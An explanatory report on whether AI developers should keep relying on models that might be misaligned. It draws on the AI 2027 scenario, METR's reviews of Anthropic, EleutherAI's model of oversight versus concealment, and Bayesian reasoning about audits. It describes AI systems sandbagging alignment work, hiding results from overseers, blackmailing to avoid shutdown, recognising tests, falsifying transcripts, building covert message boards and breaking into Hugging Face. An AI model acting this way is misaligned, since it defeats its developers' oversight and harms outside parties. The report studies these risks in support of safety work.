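# Deciding whether to continue AI development when it is unclear whether the AI systems serve their developers

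## What has to be decided, and why it is hard

AI companies now use AI systems to do much of the work of building the next ones, including writing code, running experiments and generating training data. People check as much of this work as they have time for. No developer can yet look inside a model and confirm that it pursues the aims its developer intended. A company can therefore have a powerful model, a partly finished successor that the model helped build, and a handful of signs that the model works against the company's purposes, each with an innocent explanation. With rivals a few months behind, the company has to choose whether to keep using the model, slow down or stop. Several companies faced versions of this choice in 2026.

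Some terms come up throughout. A *frontier model* is an AI model at or near the highest general capability that anyone has reached so far. Developers build one in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and longest stage, the model learns from a very large body of data, mostly by predicting the next piece of text. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it towards whatever behaviour scored well. Much of the worry starts here, because a score reflects only what the grader could see: a model that hides a failure well enough earns the same score as a model that succeeded. A *misaligned* model pursues aims that its developer did not intend and would reject. (Talk of a model's "aims" is shorthand for how it steadily behaves, and leaves open whether anything in it resembles wanting.)

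*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. A *pause* is a halt to a named activity, such as training, testing, internal use or release, until some condition is met. It matters which activity the company halts, because a company that holds back a release may still be using the model to develop its successor, which is the activity that concerns people most.

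### The case of Agent-4

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a well-known fictional illustration of the problem. It tells a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake human ability. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material as a narrative. The team drew on trend extrapolation, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

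The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the field, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain concentrates on building models that speed up AI research. The speedup is expressed as a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks the company's human staff would need without AI to match one week of progress in training methods with AI help. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 10 by June 2027. In September 2027, Agent-4 raises it to about 50, or roughly a year of progress every week. Some 300,000 copies of Agent-4 run at about 50 times human thinking speed, and the human researchers can barely follow what the copies do.

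Agent-4 is misaligned, although nobody at OpenBrain knows this for certain. OpenBrain has a written specification of how its models should behave, but training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part of training rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions it could not distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. As a result, Agent-4 succeeds at tasks, advances AI research, gathers influence, and treats the rest of the specification as a constraint to work around. It does not try to break out of its datacentre. As long as it looks trustworthy, OpenBrain will let it design Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 serve Agent-4.

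OpenBrain has given the job of testing Agent-4 to the previous model, Agent-3, and the evidence that reaches the human researchers is a patchwork:

- Agent-3 adds random "noise" to copies of Agent-4 and finds that they get better at some alignment tasks (research into making models serve their developers), though not at most other tasks. Noise should make a model worse. An improvement suggests that the undisturbed model was holding back, and that the noise disrupted whatever computation the holding back required.
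- Probes, which are detectors that researchers train on many examples of bad behaviour, keep reacting as if Agent-4 were thinking about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during work that has nothing to do with either. But Agent-4 does alignment research, so it has a legitimate reason to think about both, and the probes are prone to false alarms. For all OpenBrain knows, every alarm is false.
- The researchers have also built "model organisms", models that they made misaligned on purpose. These stay misaligned through further training, and the company's methods fail to reveal it.
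- Agent-4 passes its staged tests, in which it gets an apparent opportunity to misbehave. The tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it can recognise them.

The model organisms are evidence about OpenBrain's methods but don't show whether Agent-4 is misaligned. They make the clean test results much less reassuring, since a misaligned model would have passed too. The remaining evidence is the noise result and the probes. Either alone could be one more oddity in a field full of them, but together they look like a pattern. OpenBrain is lucky to have even this much evidence, since Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that scheming of this kind would go undetected.

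### The committee's vote

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a more transparent successor, even if that successor is weaker. The company's leaders are interested but hesitate, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Then a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already worried about how much power one private company holds, expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee. The committee is a joint management body of company leaders and several government employees, with no members from outside the company and the government.

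The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure machines with Agent-3 monitoring it. They add that a slowdown would lose America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, neither of which looks likely. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work goes on at almost full speed.

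The story splits into two branches, one where the committee votes 6–4 to continue internal use of Agent-4 and one where it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Both branches start from the same evidence and arguments, and two members changing sides would turn one outcome into the other.

In the "race" ending, OpenBrain edits the specification and retrains the model a little, which removes the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4, and OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Agent-5 learns which evidence would alarm the committee and keeps it from appearing. By the end of the year, people have probably lost their last plausible chance of keeping control, although nothing has visibly gone wrong and the economy is booming. American and Chinese AI systems later negotiate a sham peace between their countries and merge into a single successor,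 which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain first keeps Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory through which its copies coordinate, so that they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and ask each the same questions about its past research. The copies contradict one another. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to interpret the inside of a neural network and had hidden the results. It shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which reasons in readable English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can see what it is doing. It multiplies research speed by 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

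OpenBrain loses its lead by taking the slower route. The President restores part of it by closing the other big American projects and transferring most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Later models in the Safer series are aligned, and a real treaty with China follows. Even so, in April 2028 the alignment team again faces the question of whether to continue when it is unclear whether the AI systems serve their developers. AI systems wrote most of the safety case for the newest model, and some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close. The scenario ends happily for most people, but a very small group controls the AI systems.

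The committee gets proof against Agent-4 only in the second branch, and only because it has already restricted the model. The four cautious members in the first branch could not have produced that proof, because the necessary tests required the slowdown they failed to secure. A rule of waiting for conclusive evidence before stopping would therefore have led this company to disaster.

### A forecast, and a doubtful one

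*AI 2027* states that it aims for predictive accuracy and is not a recommendation. According to a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI when they published the scenario, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They think slowing down is the better choice in the vote, but they reject many of the decisions in both branches. The happier ending is their best guess at how people might muddle through with a good deal of luck.

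Some critics doubt even that. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) is a largely admiring review on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. It treats the race ending as the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. *AI 2027* had already conceded part of this in an appendix, which says that the slowdown ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions.

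A narrower objection concerns the committee's vote. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and knows the techniques for catching a model like itself, so it should see the investigation coming and act before the committee locks its shared memory. When a reader raised this, one author replied that the story could still make sense. Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but much weaker at company politics. The committee might also decide out of Agent-4's sight and act before it could respond. Breaking out early would have been very risky for Agent-4. If it could have persuaded the committee, the author added, the result would be the story's race ending.

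The reader replied that doing nothing is risky for Agent-4 too. It could have planted a hidden way back into the network. It could have let a competitor steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and blamed the thief's skill, or leaked damaging facts about the committee's cautious members. The committee would also struggle to act in secret, since locking the memory would probably take planning and testing on a network that Agent-4 guards. The author called this the best objection so far and granted that the strategies were plausible, though none had come up in the team's wargames. But the author still doubted that they were low-risk, and thought that the political one might only make the slowdown ending less likely. If the objection holds, the chance to slow down can pass before anyone has assembled the evidence for doing so, and a real company would have to act on less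 evidence than OpenBrain had.

### How this differs from an ordinary product-safety decision

A developer that suspects its AI systems do not serve it has to act on incomplete evidence, and those same systems do much of its work, including some of the research that would expose them. In the fictional scenario AI 2027, Agent-4 deliberately underperforms on the small share of alignment research that might reveal its scheming. In the race ending, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading a model's internal workings, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are benign. Even without such deception, a company that relies on AI systems to test AI systems can trust a good result only as far as it can trust the systems that produced it.

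The carmaker can also recall the car, but a company that continues with a misaligned model may be unable to reverse that decision, because the model's successor inherits its aims and people give that successor more and more control. In the race ending, the committee has about two months in which it could still change course, and it spends them reassured that nothing bad has happened. A needless pause is usually easier to undo, since the company can switch the model back on. This difference favours caution, although a company may not regain a lead it loses to a rival during the pause.

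The risk of waiting depends on what competitors do. OpenBrain can estimate how long its tests will take, but it cannot control how far behind DeepCent is or how careful DeepCent will be. In both endings, DeepCent's own model also turns out to be misaligned. This strengthens the case for continuing, because a halt by one company does not stop the danger if a less careful company carries on. A longer lead does not necessarily make a company more willing to wait. By November 2027 in the race ending, DeepCent has slipped to three months behind and China offers large concessions for a treaty, yet OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?"

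The people deciding also stand to gain from continuing. The company's leaders have a business to protect, and the officials deciding with them believe that slowing down means losing to China. None of them wants an AI takeover, which would destroy them too, so bad faith is not the main danger. But their interests lead them to ask for less proof that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a few quick fixes persuade them that the model is safe. In the slowdown ending, they shut Agent-4 down only after isolated copies of it have told contradictory lies about research they had concealed. *AI 2027* notes that most people would have needed far less evidence.

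## How developers come to depend on AI systems they cannot fully check

By the time OpenBrain's committee votes on Agent-4, the model does most of the company's research and guards its network. OpenBrain handed over one task after another, and each handover looked reasonable because the previous one had gone well. Real AI companies are partway through the same process.

### What it means to trust a model

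*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a widely used account of trust inside organisations, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the one trusting, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". An engineer who reads every line of code a model writes can use the model without trusting it. Trust starts when the engineer accepts some lines unread. A company that accepts code it lacks the staff to read in full has made itself vulnerable, even if nobody there feels confident.

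Mayer, Davis and Schoorman argue that people judge whether someone deserves trust by that person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant area. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any reward. Integrity is keeping to principles which the person who trusts them accepts. In an AI model, benevolence would be a steady tendency to act in the developer's interest even where training never rewarded it, and integrity would include reporting a failed experiment as a failure.

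Good work is evidence of a model's ability but poor evidence of its benevolence or integrity, because a misaligned model that gains by looking useful would do the same good work. People reasonably infer a colleague's good character from a good record, since few humans can keep up a pretence for years. That inference is much weaker for a model, which might behave well until it could gain by misbehaving. Researchers at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, illustrate the difficulty with a hypothetical model that is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in controlled laboratory settings. They ask what would make its developer comfortable deploying it widely.

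A model's work record is still some evidence of whether it serves its developers. Months of unsupervised work without sabotage rule out a model that sabotages at every opportunity, and reporting mistakes nobody would have noticed is some evidence of integrity. Tests for misalignment try to create opportunities for a model to sabotage work or hide mistakes. But a record cannot show how a model will act in a situation it has not yet faced, such as its first real chance to shape a successor.

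### From writing code to guarding the network

Reliance tends to begin with code, because code is relatively easy to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company accepted into its shared codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers now direct and review the work instead of typing it, and lines of code per engineer per day have risen eightfold. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures quantity and not quality. But more code also means more to check, so an engineer who used to read everything must now read eight times as fast, read an eighth of it, or ask a model to read it.

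A model can review code at any hour and catch many mistakes. But if a copy of that model or a closely related model wrote the code, the reviewer probably has the same blind spots and may share any misalignment.

Developers next hand over experiments. The model chooses settings, launches jobs, discards failed runs and writes a summary for a researcher. Checking that summary properly means repeating some of the work, which takes computing power and attention, so it is tempting to check surprising results and accept expected ones. Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its research has reached this stage. In September, Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, according to the company, the share Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leads" is a level on Anthropic's own scale at which the model takes the lead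 and people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the measurement also relies partly on Claude.

Models then start to protect the company's systems and monitor other models. OpenAI has predicted that models will soon do most security work. Companies are clearly under pressure to hand this work over, because people cannot read the logs of thousands of AI agents working at once. Doing so also makes it riskier to stop using the models. Withdrawing a model from writing code only slows a company down, but withdrawing the model that guards its network removes protection just when the company has become worried.

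Throughout this process, the amount of human checking can stay constant or even rise. Its share falls because the models' output grows faster.

### METR's review of Anthropic

A company that lets a model write most of its code may gain little speed if writing code was not what slowed it down. Outside evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in California that tests frontier models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use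 of its models.

METR's best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 on well-specified tasks, where success is clearly defined and usually easiest to score. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the review quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

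That figure depends on the method. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR says the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes new models that the public has not seen, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anyone judging only from released models would have missed part of the acceleration.

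METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, but calls this number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them little thought and one person's speedup does not carry over to the whole company. An earlier study, cited in METR's survey of AI use published in May (METR, 2026), also gives reason for caution, since people in it overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average.

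Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them as the right trade-off. The estimate of AI's contribution therefore depends heavily on METR's judgement, and the benchmark trend is better supported than the explanation for it.

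People still run the process. Infobae reports that researchers mostly use the models as assistants, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. METR also saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

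Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI help doubles the pace of progress, so that two years of progress take one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup was "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models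 of mid-July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this claim on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, but they show that the threshold is awkward to apply, since METR's range of plausible values runs from well below the threshold to well above it.

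### Getting used to warning signs

A company that depends on a model has reasons to explain away signs that something is wrong with it. The best-known study of how competent people come to do this is *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), in which the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber rings that sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets.

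The space shuttle's boosters were designed so that hot gas would never damage their O-rings, but it did on the second flight, in 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, ran tests and worked out how much erosion a ring could survive. They found the damage well within that limit and noted that a second ring stood behind the first. They recorded the risk as acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. More damage followed, some of it worse, and each time the engineers analysed it and widened the range they regarded as normal.

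Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. In her account, the managers followed NASA's procedures and, in doing so, came to expect an anomaly. They did not knowingly gamble with lives. The warnings were easy to discount because clean flights came between the damaged ones, single results were ambiguous, and damage eventually became routine.

The night before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The presidential commission on the accident found seal damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or lower, but on only three of the twenty warmer flights. The engineers had these numbers before the launch, but nobody had compared them this way.

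Much of this applies to AI development. An odd result comes with an innocent explanation, as the probe alarms about Agent-4 did. The developer makes a fix, repeats the test and moves on, then judges the next odd result by a slightly broader idea of what is normal. Vaughan also described how information is lost as it passes up a hierarchy. If models write the summaries, the people at the top also depend on the models to understand the problem.

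An AI model, unlike the rubber O-rings on NASA's space shuttle, may change its behaviour to pass inspection. Retraining can also hide a model's warning signs without fixing the underlying problem, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*. But AI developers can test more extensively than NASA could, because they can run a copy of a model thousands of times under different conditions, while NASA had two dozen shuttle flights to learn from.

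Another weakness of the comparison is that Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster. Organisations constantly accept anomalies and are often right to, and a developer that stopped for every strange output would never finish training a model. Her account therefore cannot show that a particular oddity in a model is dangerous. It does support writing down which anomalies would be unacceptable before anyone has a stake in the answer. Anthropic's threshold is an example, and the company declared it met before it was sure that any existing model had crossed it, which is the reverse of what happened at NASA. The August report is closer to Vaughan's pattern, because its public version gave a more reassuring answer than its private one.

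### A race between overseers and models

Better AI models are better at both finding and hiding misbehaviour, but they help developers find it only while they mostly cooperate. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has used equations to describe this race between detection and concealment. It counts behaviour as *uncooperative* if a thorough later audit would flag it and if it tends to produce the same behaviour in successor systems. Each task is judged separately, so a single model can be uncooperative on 5% of its tasks.

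The main variables are:

- $q_u$, the uncooperative share of the AI labour that goes into building new AI, which starts at 5%, and $q_c$, the cooperative remainder.
- $q_h$, human labour relative to AI labour. EleutherAI holds human labour fixed, so $q_h$ shrinks as AI labour grows.
- $b$, the stock of misbehaviour that people have observed but not fixed, and $s$, the stock they have fixed.
- $e$, the stock of things that make misbehaviour hard to see. Uncooperative AI adds to it by developing ways to evade monitoring, and automation adds to it anyway by making systems larger and stranger.

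Cooperative AI and people add to $b$, and a steady fraction of $b$ moves into $s$. The uncooperative share then changes as follows:

$$q_u' = \gamma\left(\frac{F_u}{F} - q_u\right)$$

$$F_u = (1 - O_{\mathrm{fix}})(k_{cu}q_c + k_{hu}q_h + k_{uu}q_u), \qquad O_{\mathrm{fix}} = \frac{s}{b+s+e}$$

Here $F_u/F$ is the uncooperative fraction of newly produced AI labour, and $\gamma$ sets how fast new systems replace old ones. The coefficients $k_{cu}$ and $k_{hu}$ are *leakage*, the rates at which cooperative AI and people accidentally produce uncooperative AI. $k_{uu}$ is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour, and EleutherAI's central assumption is that they do equally well. $O_{\mathrm{fix}}$ is the proportion of misbehaviour that existing fixes catch. The equations measure time by the growth of AI labour, so the same path takes fewer months when growth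 is faster.

A simplified case shows why the fixes matter so much. Suppose that human labour has become negligible, both kinds of AI labour reproduce equally well, and every fix turns uncooperative work into cooperative work. Writing $k$ for leakage and $O$ for the proportion caught, the uncooperative share settles at

$$q_u = \frac{(1-O)k}{O + k - Ok}.$$

With leakage of 6%, the uncooperative share is about 19% if the fixes catch a fifth of the misbehaviour and about 8% if they catch two fifths. If they catch nothing, the share rises to 100% however small the leakage, because cooperative labour accidentally produces some uncooperative labour, while uncooperative labour produces no cooperative labour. The full version gives worse results because $O$ falls as uncooperative labour gets better at evasion.

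EleutherAI divides the outcomes at an uncooperative share of 10%, a threshold it admits is somewhat arbitrary. Either oversight keeps the share below 10% permanently, or the share passes 10% and then settles at a higher level or reaches complete takeover. On the central estimates, it crosses 10% roughly 1.4 years after *parity*, the point where AI and human labour contribute equally, and settles at about 25%. Nothing special happens at parity, and no single handover decides the outcome. When EleutherAI varied the uncertain quantities at random, 35% of the simulated worlds ended well.

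METR's figures allow a rough guess at how close Anthropic is to parity. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would work at 1.2 times its old pace, which is 40% below its current pace. At parity, removing AI would halve progress. The comparison is imprecise because progress on tests is not the same as labour, and Anthropic's old pace already included some help from AI.

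The central path would fall below 10% if leakage were half the estimate, or if uncooperative labour reproduced about 30% less effectively than cooperative labour. It would also fall below 10% if developers invested three times as much in monitoring, or fixed known problems six times as fast. Faster fixing alone cannot push the share much below 8%, because developers can only fix problems that have been found. Better human work alone changes where the path starts but not where it ends.

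The most doubtful assumption is that all the misbehaviour developers observe today is self-propagating. EleutherAI says this is not true now but expects it to become truer. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share settles at a comfortably low level of around 1.5%. The equations also keep leakage constant, assume that fixes never hit cooperative work by mistake, and leave out policy changes by developers or governments that see trouble coming. Some omissions make the risk look too low. For instance, a few kinds of misbehaviour might spread much better than the average. The 25% figure depends too heavily on these assumptions to serve as a forecast. The equations are more useful for showing which quantities most need measuring, and EleutherAI singles out leakage and self-propagation as both important and hard to observe.

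The simulations also suggest how much a developer could learn from the misbehaviour it observes. If the observed rate at parity is no higher than today's, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60%, and if it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. But for every good path in the simulations, there is a bad one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. A sudden change, like the arrival of Agent-4, usually causes a noticeable temporary rise in the observed rate, because new uncooperative systems need time to learn to hide their misbehaviour. A gradual increase in uncooperativeness may cause no such rise, and people also tend to get used to gradual changes.

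EleutherAI recommends that developers keep old models and the settings in which they worked, and audit them again with newer methods to find out how much the original audits missed. It also raises the possibility of building new AI with older, better-understood systems instead of the latest ones, for reasons similar to those behind waiting periods.

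## What evidence can show about whether an AI serves its developer

In EleutherAI's simulations, developers observe almost the same amount of misbehaviour in some good futures as in some bad ones. Developers therefore can't tell whether a model serves them just by counting incidents. Companies also put the model through staged tests, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, and examine the activity inside its neural network.

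All of this evidence is indirect. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic defined misalignment as a hidden property of a particular computation (the definition is reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report*). A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. They might object, for example, because it is unethical, illegal or contrary to Claude's "constitution", Anthropic's written statement of how the model should behave. Honest mistakes don't count as misalignment, and a misaligned computation may produce output that looks harmless.

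Anthropic calls misalignment *coherent* if the model is working towards a goal the company disfavours. It calls misalignment *pervasive* if it appears across a broad range of situations, and *context-dependent* if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. A clean test record is good evidence against pervasive misalignment but much weaker evidence against context-dependent misalignment.

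### What one audit can establish

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is misaligned. It has an audit that flags 60% of misaligned models and, by mistake, 20% of loyal ones. (These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the real rates for frontier models, because nobody knows which frontier models are misaligned.)

Now imagine 1,000 such models, of which 100 are misaligned and 900 are loyal. The audit flags 60 of the misaligned models and 180 of the loyal ones. Of the 240 flagged models, a quarter are misaligned, so an alarm raises the chance of misalignment from 10% to 25%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

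$$P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.6\times0.1}{0.6\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}=0.25$$

The other 760 models pass the audit, and 40 of them are misaligned, so a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment to about 5%. An alarm is serious, but three out of four alarms are false, so an executive who wants to continue development can honestly argue for doing so.

The calculation changes if the model can tell when it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose this halves the audit's detection rate to 30%, because half of the misaligned models that would have been caught now behave well. The audit then passes 70 misaligned models along with 720 loyal ones, so a clean result leaves the chance of misalignment at about 9%, barely lower than before the audit. If detection fell to 20%, the audit would flag loyal and misaligned models equally often and would be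 worthless. Below 20%, a clean result would slightly raise the chance of misalignment, since misaligned models would pass more often than loyal ones.

Repeating the audit removes only the part of the error that comes from luck. If the runs were independent, three clean results in a row would lower the chance that the model is misaligned from 10% to about 1.4%. But they aren't independent, because a misaligned model that passes by recognising the scenario will recognise it again in the next run. In the extreme case, where every model gets the same result each time, a hundred clean runs leave the chance at 5%, where it was after the first. A different kind of evidence, one that fails for different reasons, is more useful than another run.

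The starting figure matters as much as the audit. The same alarm would raise a starting estimate of 1% to about 3%, and one of 30% to 56%. Two committee members can therefore agree on the audit's findings and still vote differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) based its prior expectations on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned research model. These are reasonable grounds, but experience with earlier models becomes a weaker guide as new models become more capable.

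### Behaviour in tests

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) describe frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data in staged tests. Their work from the previous year described models that blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down.

If a model misbehaves in a test, that shows it can behave that way in some circumstances, but not how often those circumstances arise in practice. A loyal model can also fail a test, for instance because the instructions were ambiguous or because it took an implausible scenario for fiction and played along.

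A misaligned model can pass a test by recognising it as one. The blackmail experiments of 2025 suggest how much this might matter. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. The runs weren't randomly assigned to these two groups, so whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail more tempting. Still, the gap is far larger than the halving in the worked example.

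Models have since become more likely to notice when they are being tested. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a published account of how it tested the model, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Researchers can set aside the runs where a model mentions this. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was aware of being tested at significant rates and did not always say so.

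One way to test audits is to plant a hidden aim in a model and see whether auditors can find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit the quirks of reward models, the automated graders that score answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing dozens of these quirks, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of the quirks and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited quirks that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim and not just a set of habits.

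Four teams investigated the model without knowing what the aim was, and three found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data. Between them, they analyzed its internal activity, tried unusual prompts and searched the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the aim.

This is encouraging for a company auditing its own models, but much less so for an outsider with ordinary access. The exercise involved only one model and four teams. The planted aim left traces in the training documents, but an aim that arose by accident might not. The teams also had no loyal model to examine for comparison, so the exercise gives a rough detection rate but not the false-alarm rate that Bayes' rule also requires.

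### The break-in at Hugging Face

Incidents avoid one weakness of staged tests because nobody wrote the scenario. The most closely studied incident began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent here is one running copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task over many steps.) The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI to produce it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

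OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The ExploitGym paper estimates that roughly 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the target cannot be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were using the same internal store of software packages, and used it as a message board.

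About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over this board, and about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had turned off its cybersecurity filters for the tests.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have submitted it for full marks. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they expected a grader to check their transcripts (the records of their actions) and disqualify any flag obtained by the wrong route. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a grader that OpenAI had not implemented. They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, falsify their transcripts and interfere with the scoring. One agent acted as a kind of manager,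 sending about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

The attack grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next day the agents gained access to the company's servers. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board quickly joined in. METR had AI systems classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in information about the grader or access to it, and 89 showed interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The AI systems classified finding out about the grader as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or transcripts as the main motive for about 30%. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

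There were signs of trouble before the break-in. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on 26 June one agent gained administrator access to the package store. Heavy agent activity then caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI investigated, paused some of its tests, replaced the store with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. It had wiped the old message board, but the models still tended to build one, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were passing messages through the new copy.

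A clean incident record can also be misleading, because incidents can go unnoticed. According to thezvi, Anthropic unintentionally gave its models internet access in 141,006 test runs, and in three cases the models hacked real websites. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

### Misaligned aims or misdirected effort

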